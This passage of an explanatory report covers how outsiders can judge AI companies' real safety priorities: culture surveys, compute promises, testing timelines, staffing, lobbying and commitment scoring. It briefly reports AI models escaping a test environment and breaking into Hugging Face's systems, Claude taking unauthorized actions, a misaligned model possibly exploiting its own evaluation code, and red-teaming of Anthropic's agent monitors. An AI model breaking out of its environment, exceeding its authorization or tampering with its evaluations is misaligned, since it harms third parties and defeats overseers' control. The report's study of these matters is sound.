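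*Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on technology companies. The researchers interviewed 30 employees at five technology businesses in the United Kingdom, including an internet provider and two software companies. Employees said that values helped them act ethically when they saw plenty of good examples around them and when people fully believed in the values. However, the companies had agreed to take part, and the researchers' only measure of conduct was what employees told them, most of which Argyris would have called espoused theory.

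Maile and colleagues also criticize Anthropic's 23-page safety framework for including almost nothing about values. Anthropic discusses its values in other documents, and an outsider can check a required safeguard more easily than a value. The criticism has more force inside the company, where staff will face situations that Anthropic did not foresee when it wrote the framework.

A values document can also do harm if leaders treat it as a description of the company. A post on The Fieldbuilder's Blog about AI safety organizations gives the example of "psychological safety", meaning that staff can speak up without fear. Once the document lists this value, leaders may discount an employee's complaint because they assume everyone already feels safe. The post recommends treating the document as a hypothesis about the organization and changing it when experience contradicts it. This advice rests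 on one writer's experience, but an employee at any AI company could follow it by writing down what a newcomer would expect from the values page and comparing that with what happens.

### From integrity and respect to AI safety

None of these studies measured whether a company's AI models were safe. Guiso and colleagues grouped safety with health, flexible hours and work-life balance, and their survey question was about physical safety at work. Raghunandan and Rajgopal counted fines for dangerous workplaces.

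A good integrity score cannot substitute for a measure of safety either, because honest managers can still misjudge a technical risk. In their 2013 paper, Guiso and colleagues used the question about physical safety to control for employees' general contentment because they expected physical safety to have little to do with managers' integrity.

Employees can also judge respect and integrity better than they can judge the risk from a model. They find out every week whether their managers treat them decently and keep their word. Few see safety test results, and the worst accidents that a safety framework is meant to prevent may never have happened anywhere. Low staff ratings for honesty would still be a reason to doubt a company's safety promises, but high ratings would be only weak evidence that its safeguards work.

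The finding that probably applies best to AI companies is that statements that are easy to make are uninformative, because an AI company can put a value on its website as easily as any other company can. Nobody can confirm this by repeating the study of 197 companies on frontier developers, because METR's collection of safety frameworks covers only twelve companies, and with twelve, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Anyone judging an AI company therefore has to look closely at what that company does.

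## How researchers find the values an organization acts on

Almost everyone at an AI company would say yes to a question as general as "is safety important here?", because agreeing is easy and the question mentions no other aim. An employee who has seen the company put the schedule ahead of safety every time the two conflicted can still say yes, so the answer reveals only espoused theory.

It is more useful to ask about a particular conflict an organization has faced than about its values in general. For example, a researcher might ask what happened the last time a test result threatened a launch date. Researchers have developed several methods for studying such conflicts, which differ greatly in how much access to the organization they need.

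### The left-hand column

The cheapest method needs only paper and someone directly involved in a problem. Argyris calls it the "Left-Hand-Right-Hand Case Method" in *Organizational Traps*. edX's *Left-Hand Column Case* gives instructions adapted from a handbook by the management writer Peter Senge. Each participant picks a difficult problem from about the past month and takes five minutes to describe it. The participant then draws a line down a page and writes the conversation in the right-hand column, either as it happened or as it would probably go. Next, the participant fills the left-hand column with what they thought and felt but did not say. A partner asks what they were trying to achieve, why they kept quiet and what they lost by doing so. Finally, the participant rewrites the conversation to include some of the hidden thoughts.

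Here is an invented example. Maya runs safety testing at an AI company, and two days before a launch she meets the product lead.

| What Maya thought | What they said |
|---|---|
| He has already promised customers Thursday. | The product lead asked whether testing would block Thursday's launch. |
| The second run was worse than the first and I don't know why. If I say "block", I'll be the one who delayed everything. | Maya said there was "some variance" in one test and her team was looking into it. |
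| He doesn't want to know how much variance. | He said that sounded manageable and asked her to follow up after the launch. |
| We never follow up after a launch. | Maya agreed. |

The minutes of this meeting would show that testing raised no objection. Maya's left-hand column suggests an unwritten rule that people don't mention a problem that could move the date until they can prove it is serious. But she may have misjudged the product lead. If he wrote "I wish she would tell me whether this matters" on his own page, the problem would partly be how the two of them talk, and he might have accepted a delay. It therefore helps to have several people write up the same meeting separately.

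Argyris (1991), in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, describes a chief executive who wrote such a page about a planned meeting, then discussed the page with his subordinates instead of holding the meeting. He learned that he made them wary by diplomatically pretending that everyone agreed.

The exercise depends on memory and candor. The consultant in Anderson's account described his own method wrongly until a tape showed otherwise, and a tape cannot record what someone was thinking. People will also soften what they write if their manager is going to read it. A journalist can still use the technique by asking a source what they thought but did not say at each point in a meeting.

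### Safety climate

Dov Zohar, an organizational psychologist, studies safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much priority safety actually gets when it competes with aims such as speed or output. Employees work under many conflicting policies, none of which tells them which matters most. So they infer what managers will reward from what managers do when these aims conflict. If supervisors keep relaxing safety procedures when production pressure rises, workers will conclude that safety has low priority, even if the official policy puts it first.

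In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) studied 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 factories. Workers anonymously rated 16 statements about top management and 16 about their direct supervisor. Of those invited, 88% took part. Over the next three months, researchers observed each group seven times at random moments and recorded how often people worked safely. A senior inspector separately audited the hazards at each factory.

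Workers' ratings of top management correlated at 0.46 with the inspector's scores, and their ratings of supervisors correlated at 0.38 with safe behavior in the group. With only 36 factories, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.69. Even so, workers' views of their managers predicted something that outsiders measured independently. Guiso and colleagues could not show this for advertised values.

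Zohar and Luria also found that company policy reached workers mainly through their supervisors. Ratings of top management and of supervisors correlated at 0.41, so supervisors partly followed the company's lead. But after the researchers accounted for the climate in each group, the company's climate had no detectable effect of its own on safe behavior. They attribute this to supervisors praising or criticizing people every day, while decisions about pay and promotion come months later. If this holds in AI companies, a chief executive's sincere commitment to safety will do little for model testing unless the testing team's managers share it.

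Supervisors could be stricter or laxer than company policy. Of the groups whose climate differed from their factory's by at least one standard deviation, Zohar and Luria found that 84.2% had a better climate than the factory. They suggest that top managers tolerate a stricter supervisor more readily than a laxer one, perhaps only while the strictness has few drawbacks. The percentage should be treated with some caution, because on average workers rated supervisors lower (3.37 out of 5) than top management (3.69), and they rated them on different statements.

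Still, good teams can exist in careless companies. Zohar and Luria's later paper *Group Leaders as Gatekeepers* found that where a company's safety climate was poor, inspiring supervisors kept up a better one in their groups. A visitor who meets only one conscientious safety team may therefore think too well of the company. This mistake is probably more likely at an AI company than in a factory. In the 2005 study, groups within a factory differed somewhat less where the work was repetitive and bound by detailed rules, and little AI research is like that.

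Zohar's theory is about conflicts between aims, but only three of the questionnaire's 16 statements about top management explicitly mention a competing concern such as cost or the schedule. Others concern talk, for example whether management "regularly holds safety-awareness events". Workers who gave managers high marks for talk also gave them high marks for action, so Zohar and Luria combined everything into one score. A company could therefore raise its score by talking more about safety, without changing any decision. A version for AI companies should ask mostly about conflicts and score talk separately. Engineers can answer questions about conflicts, such as whether a manager delayed a launch because a test was unfinished, even if they cannot judge how dangerous a model is.

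### Behavioral integrity

Tony Simons, a management researcher at Cornell University, studies behavioral integrity, the match employees perceive between a manager's words and deeds. Researchers measure it by asking employees how strongly they agree that their manager keeps promises and practices what he or she preaches.

The meta-analysis *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* combined 35 samples of employees. After correction for measurement error, behavioral integrity correlated at 0.78 with trust in the leader and at 0.56 with emotional commitment to the organization. Its correlations with performance were weaker, at 0.27 for assigned tasks and 0.26 for voluntary help beyond the job. The correlation with assigned tasks varied widely, from almost zero in some populations to about 0.5 in others.

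The link with trust is less impressive than it looks, because asking employees whether their manager keeps promises is close to asking whether they trust the manager. Most of the studies also measured everything at once, so they cannot show which came first.

The larger problem for judging safety is that Simons deliberately left moral content out of the definition of behavioral integrity. A chief executive who announces that speed comes first, and then acts accordingly, has excellent integrity in this sense. Survey questions therefore have to name the value being studied. Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues did this in *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, a study of 658 nurses at four American hospitals. The nurses rated six statements, including "Regarding safety, my head nurse delivers the consequences he or she describes", in three surveys six months apart.

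Nurses who rated their head nurse higher in the first survey reported fewer injuries of their own over the next six months (a correlation of −0.38) and over the six months after that (−0.19). They also tended to report a slightly larger share of their injuries to the hospital. Because the surveys were spaced over time, this is better evidence than a single questionnaire, although the same nurses supplied both the ratings and these injury counts.

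Hannes Leroy and colleagues studied 54 nursing teams in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety* (2012). They found that when head nurses' actions matched their words on safety, their teams gave safety higher priority and felt safer speaking up. Teams that gave safety higher priority reported fewer treatment errors, while teams that felt safer speaking up reported more. We therefore can't tell from a low number of internal incident reports alone whether an AI company's staff are careful or afraid to report.

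### Leaders' choices and daily work

Edgar Schein inferred an organization's real priorities from what its leaders do. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, he lists what they regularly pay attention to and measure, how they respond to crises, where they put resources, what behavior they model, and whom they reward, hire, promote and dismiss. He treats formal statements of philosophy as secondary because they shape a culture only if they agree with what leaders do.

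An employee can apply the list to the last six months by asking which numbers the chief executive asked about every week, who got the chips when two teams wanted the same ones, and whether the company promoted the person who shipped a model on time or the one who found the flaw in it. A crisis is especially informative because leaders have to choose before they can prepare a message. But one crisis can mislead, because a company may behave unusually well while reporters are watching. Bisbey et al. (2019) suggest in *Safety Culture* that a safety culture depends partly on consistency over time. Outsiders can see some of these signs, such as staffing and computing power, without permission.

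Ethnographers spend long periods watching people work. To compare a written procedure with actual practice, an ethnographer follows several real cases from start to finish, notes each step that someone skips, delays or hands to somebody else, and then asks why. The ethnographer also compares calm weeks with hurried ones. Many departures from the procedure are harmless, because no procedure covers every situation. Departures that occur mainly before a deadline are more revealing, because they suggest that people set the procedure aside when it would slow them down.

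Observing people at work can also correct the results of a questionnaire. At one hospital, researchers surveyed four teams, and members said they felt very safe speaking up. When the researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed staff, they found examples of people staying silent.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can show | Who can use it | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
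| Left-hand column | Concerns that people kept to themselves in a meeting | Anyone who attended, or an outsider with willing sources | Soften the thoughts or choose a harmless meeting |
| Safety-climate survey | Which aim staff expect managers to reward, team by team | The company, or an outsider who can reach most of the staff | Hold the survey just after a safety campaign |
| Behavioral-integrity survey | Whether staff think managers keep their word | The company, or an outsider who can reach most of the staff | Promise less |
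| Schein's signs | Where attention, money and promotions go | Employees and directors; outsiders see part of it | Relabel ordinary work as safety spending |
| Watching the work | Where and when practice departs from procedure | A researcher with weeks or months on site | Offer a model team or a quiet week |

A company can raise its integrity score by promising less. A manager who stops making promises the company cannot keep has become more honest, but the public is no safer, so a rising score means little unless the promises have stayed the same. At AI companies, many employees also own shares that could lose value if survey results are bad, so anonymity alone does not guarantee frank answers.

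### Inside frontier AI companies

Outsiders have used parts of these methods at frontier AI companies, but mostly to study technical safeguards and channels for raising concerns. Much other work on AI companies' safety culture relies on what the companies write about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) surveys the companies themselves rather than a sample of their staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 50% for risk culture, partly because xAI's framework mentions surveying employees. But the clause the paper quotes is about employees' forecasts of AI progress, which would not show how xAI ranks safety against speed.

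The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports AI workers who want to report dangers, surveyed company insiders. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, most of them did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. People who answer such a survey may not be typical, but a policy cannot protect staff who have never heard of it. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy that it says protects employees' right to raise issues about AI safety, the law and company rules.

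The initiative (AIWI) has also invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about how their companies manage risk. It plans to publish a report but will not compare or rank the companies. Without comparisons, employees have less reason to flatter their employer, but the report will be of limited use to someone judging one company.

Researchers have come closest to observing AI companies' work directly in embedded assessments, in which a company gives independent evaluators employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and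 August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

Neither assessment measured safety climate or behavioral integrity, so outsiders can't learn from them whether staff expect safety to take priority when it conflicts with a launch. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more assessments, which could measure both. Charnock and colleagues list interviews and questionnaires among the tools evaluators might use. They also recommend checking whether staff properly review and escalate alerts from monitoring systems, which would compare a procedure with daily practice.

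OpenAI's agreement let it remove any nonpublic information from the published report except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. A company has good reasons to hide security details, but if it could also remove its employees' answers, outsiders would learn little from a staff survey. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and that companies not be allowed to remove findings just because they are unfavorable.

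## Reading an AI company's priorities from its decisions

Most people who have to judge an AI company will never survey its staff or watch them work, but they can see part of how it uses its money, computing power, staff, time and political influence. A company cannot use the same resources for two competing aims, so these choices are harder to fake than a published statement of values. But outsiders often see only the outcome of a decision, and several motives can lead to the same outcome.

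### Money and computing power

Outsiders can estimate how much the leading AI companies spend, but not how much of it goes to safety. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending by Anthropic and two other developers separates computing for research from other computing, but has no category for safety.

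Even if a company published the share of its computing power that goes to safety, the figure would be hard to interpret, because some safety research needs few chips and one experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. How teams fare when they compete for the same chips reveals more about the company's priorities. Companies seldom disclose this, but in 2024 people close to OpenAI's Superalignment team described how that team had fared.

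### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" over four years to the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. This work was in addition to its existing efforts to improve the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

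The team grew to about 25 people. OpenAI gave it a quarterly computing budget, and its researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), *Fortune*'s account of the shortfall, draws on about six people familiar with the work. They said that senior managers routinely refused the team's flex requests. They also said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

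The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors voted to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The team may have suffered mainly from a power struggle if the five are right, but if the shortage came first, OpenAI may never have budgeted for its promise.

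Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its members. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said the company had to "keep elevating" its safety work, with more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Merging the team into wider research was not necessarily a demotion, since it could keep safety researchers from being isolated. But Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

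Keeping the promise might have taken only a small share of OpenAI's computing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. A fifth of that is 20 units, or 5 units a year for four years. If its supply later reached 1,000 units a year, those 5 units would be 0.5% of it. Such growth is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's supply roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, enough to turn 100 units into 900 in two years.

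The result changes if OpenAI meant the use of a fifth of its existing chips for all four years. The researchers would then have had 20 units every year, or 2% of the later supply. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise and could not have broken it in the first year.

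In a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz in the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work throughout the company. NDTV (2024) quotes a post in which Altman likewise promised at least 20% of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company."

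The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI, because it promised the computing for work on a problem rather than to a single team. But that problem was controlling superintelligence, and OpenAI had described the safety of its current products as separate work. If "safety efforts" includes filters for ChatGPT, OpenAI has made its promise easier to keep. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily think he was promising a fifth of all the computing OpenAI had in 2024.

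The case is fairly good evidence that the Superalignment team lost when it competed for chips, because Leike said so publicly and several other people agreed. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's priorities as a whole. Nobody has published what the other teams asked for and got, and the reply to the senators gave no figures for computing power for safety work.

Anthropic has since set itself a goal that is easier to check. In February 2026 it promised to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, but it had committed in advance to a deadline and a standard of comparison.

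### Testing time and late system cards

Launch dates are public, but companies seldom say when safety testing began or what the testers left out. Staff complaints provide some of this information. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cited OpenAI employees who had said that the company rushed the tests of its newest model. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate models, down from months. OpenAI responded that automation had made its testing more efficient.

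A company that shortens its safety testing may have become more efficient, and a small update can take less time to test than an entirely new model. To tell whether the company rushed, an outsider needs to know which tests it dropped and whether users soon found flaws that those tests would have caught. Outside testers can help by disclosing the limits of their own work. METR wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in "a relatively short time" and with only simple tools, which limits what its results can show.

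Some of the best evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic. Its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that the company had used the model to debug the software for the model's own evaluation "under time pressure", and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that by the spring the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. Anthropic then gave up some speed to repair its checks. It froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them.

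Murati testified under oath that Altman once wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers, and Murati now runs a rival company. She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not establish who was right about the safety board.

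System cards are easier to check because anyone can compare two dates. Four launches in 2025 drew criticism:

| Model | Launch | System card | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 | It had tested the tool before launch; the card came out as it opened the tool to more subscribers |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | The first release was experimental |
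| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | It was not a frontier model, so it needed no separate card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | An adviser said xAI had tested it for dangerous abilities |

Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul, and Google said it had kept its commitments. A late model card shows that the company was willing to launch without one. It does not prove that the tests were late, since the company may have finished them before launch and written them up afterwards. Customers who used Grok 4 in its first six weeks had to trust xAI's testing without seeing a report on it.

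Publishing a model card on time is now weaker evidence of a company's priorities than it was in 2025. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so a company may publish on time only to comply with the law.

### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. Anthropic says its newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that its staff were using AI agents on a scale its older controls could not handle. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its earlier work, and most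 had done so by early summer.

The transfer is stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a new safety slogan, because Anthropic put off features it could have sold. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* presents the transfer among the changes that followed the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July. But Anthropic says the transfer came first, so it was not a response to that embarrassment.

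Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the transfer, since better security protects its models from theft and customers pay for reliability and privacy. Anthropic did not publish the exit criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were, and it described the transfer only on August 31, when it had reason to show that it took security seriously. It also conceded that the effort had overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by other organizations, where the July incidents happened. The transfer shows that Anthropic would delay products for security, but it is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic would act if addressing a safety concern brought no commercial benefit.

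### Counting safety staff

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) compared safety staffing at the leading companies to a "rounding error". According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

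Differences in definition alone can't easily explain the gap between OpenAI and xAI. Small differences mean much less, because there is no standard definition of safety staff. If security and privacy work counted, Anthropic's transfer alone would have added 150 people, two-fifths of Olson's total for all four companies, and most of them would have dropped out of the count again by the summer. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, a count by team name would have fallen by 25 people even if all of them had continued the same research.

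Headcounts also leave out the growing share of work done by AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents there worked six times as many hours as employees. A small safety team with many agents may do more than a large team without them, so an outsider should ask which teams get agents as well as which get new posts.

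Job advertisements show where a company wants to grow. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. The increase is consistent with a shift toward revenue, but a company with more customers also needs more people to serve them, and the number of safety openings can grow even if their share of all openings falls. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that both companies were recruiting specialists in catastrophic risks and that OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical dangers.

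The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours saw safety-relevant openings fall at OpenAI and rise at Google DeepMind over a year. A drop can mean that a company has lost interest in safety, or that it has already hired the people it wanted. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* also points out that employers fill some senior posts without advertising them.

### Why safety researchers leave

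Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, after Sutskever and Leike. Safety researchers who leave the same company can have different reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said he had lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic, said that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to alignment research and that his decision was personal.

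Anthropic has lost safety researchers too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026 and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as The Decoder reports. He said he had seen this in himself, at Anthropic and in society, but in that passage he didn't name a decision that an outsider could check. Leike's complaint about computing power was much more useful because it was specific enough that a reporter could ask other people on the team about it.

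Many people who leave AI companies give no reason. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists four recent departures from OpenAI in August 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, without explaining any of them. People in this industry also leave because a rival offers more money, they want to start a company, or their shares have made them rich. To see whether safety staff are unusually unhappy, an outsider would have to compare how often they leave with how often other researchers at the same company do, and companies do not normally publish either figure.

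Former employees' silence does not prove that they were content, either. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. According to Kahn, Altman said publicly that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it, but a departing researcher could not have counted on the company not to use it.

### Lobbying and political money

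Calling for regulation in general commits a company to little. A bill would impose particular duties on it, so its position on the bill is better evidence of its priorities. American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. They state their positions in letters to lawmakers, some of which are public. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million in federal lobbying for 2025, and Meta about $26 million, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

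In May 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the strictly regulated "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI said it had commented at policymakers' request. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress.

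Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 as well. Anthropic asked for amendments, including weaker enforcement before harm had occurred. After legislators adopted many of them, the company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs." Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California bill, SB 53, which became law and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies that follow certain federal or European rules as complying with California's.

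The companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Brockman was among its backers, but OpenAI said the company itself had not given the network money. The network wants a single national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. That month *The New York Times* reported that Meta was putting $65 million into state elections to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. Meta has argued that state rules could stifle innovation.

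A company can care about safety and still oppose a safety bill, since the bill may be badly written, and fifty different state laws could be worse than one good national law. Its objection is more convincing if it says which rules it would accept and then supports them when a legislature considers them. Anthropic has acted more consistently with its statements than OpenAI or Meta has, but it may also gain from rules that burden its rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear to get such rules. Anthropic replied that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that it had supported the exemption.

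By August 2026 the leading developers sounded more alike. Axios reports that they had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, and Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Such a call doesn't commit any company to anything until others agree. A journalist could ask each company which bill it supports to create this mechanism, and what its lobbyists have told lawmakers about it.

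### Choosing which decisions to count

Most of these episodes are public because somebody wanted them to be. Kahn's sources had a grievance against OpenAI, and Anthropic wanted to publicize something good about its engineers. We rarely hear about a manager who gave a safety team its chips, or a tester who was afraid to ask for another week. A list of well-known episodes therefore mostly reflects which companies have staff who are willing to talk and press offices that are good at publicity.

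It helps to choose which decisions to examine before looking at how they turned out. Someone judging OpenAI could list every model it released in 2025 and 2026 and note how many days passed between each launch and its system card, instead of starting from GPT-4.1 because critics complained about it. If 18 of 20 cards were on time, the other two would look like lapses, but if only 8 were, that would suggest the company doesn't delay launches for unfinished cards. The same method works for lobbying, where the list could be every AI bill named in a company's federal filings over two years.

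## Scoring AI companies' promises against the public record

Choosing the cases in advance works for promises too. A researcher takes every promise that a group of companies made on one occasion, decides what would count as keeping each one, and then looks for evidence. The result is usually a percentage or a letter grade, which is easy to quote. But it depends on scoring rules that the people quoting it seldom know, especially the rule for cases where a company has published nothing.

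### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

The most detailed scoring of this kind covers the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had published by the end of 2024.

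The eight commitments were too vague to score directly. One includes "protecting children" but does not say how. The researchers therefore divided the text into 30 phrases, two to seven per commitment, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, called an indicator. One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. For this commitment, the researchers asked whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. To earn a point, the company had to describe protection for the weights themselves, not just cybersecurity in general.

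Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), but they would have agreed on about half by chance, since companies earned about half the available points. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%) and Anthropic second with 24 (80%), but the one-point gap means very little because the two scorers disagreed on about seven indicators per company. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%.

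The scorers counted only companies' own documents, not news reports or leaks. This treats companies alike, but it can credit a company for what it discloses rather than what it does. For example, OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research because it had written a safety framework, and the scorers had to ignore *Fortune*'s reporting on the dispute over computing power for OpenAI's Superalignment team.

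The second rule is that a company kept its point even if it also did something that worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta defends encryption as protecting users' privacy, and a yes-or-no score cannot reflect that trade-off.

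Under the third rule, a company received full marks for promises that did not apply to it. Anthropic made no models that generate images or sound, so it got all four points for labeling such content. Without those questions, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. The data-analysis company Palantir got half of its 14 points this way, and its score would have dropped from 47% to 30% without the questions that did not apply.

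Palantir's score also affects the study's most striking result, an average of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. That average is correct only if Palantir gets zero, but the researchers' detailed tables give it full marks because it does not develop frontier models. With full marks for Palantir, the average is 23% and ten companies are at zero. Both averages are low, but a company that explains in detail how it guards its weights may help thieves. Still, for each of the three questions, at least one developer had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

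### Early and late signers

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The extra two months explain little of this gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises already fitted the first group's business better.

This seems right, because the promises are better suited to a company that trains frontier models than to one that mainly sells design or sales software. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Inflection, the only July signer outside the forum, scored 37%, below the September average. Membership itself earned a company two of the 30 points, because the forum shares information about risks, but that accounts for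 only about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. Neither gap shows that the early signers were more sincere.

### What to do about silence

Suppose a researcher checks a company against 30 indicators and finds evidence that it satisfied 18 and contradicted 4. The company has disclosed nothing about the other 8.

| Treatment of the 8 undisclosed indicators | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
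| Count them as failures | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 18 of 22 | 82% |
| Count as failures only the 3 that the company had promised to report on | 18 of 25 | 72% |
| Count them as successes | 26 of 30 | 87% |

If the evidence on the other 22 is right, the company has satisfied between 60% and 87% of the indicators. Scoring it at 82% assumes that it did as well on the hidden items as on the visible ones, which is generous, since companies like to publicize what they do well.

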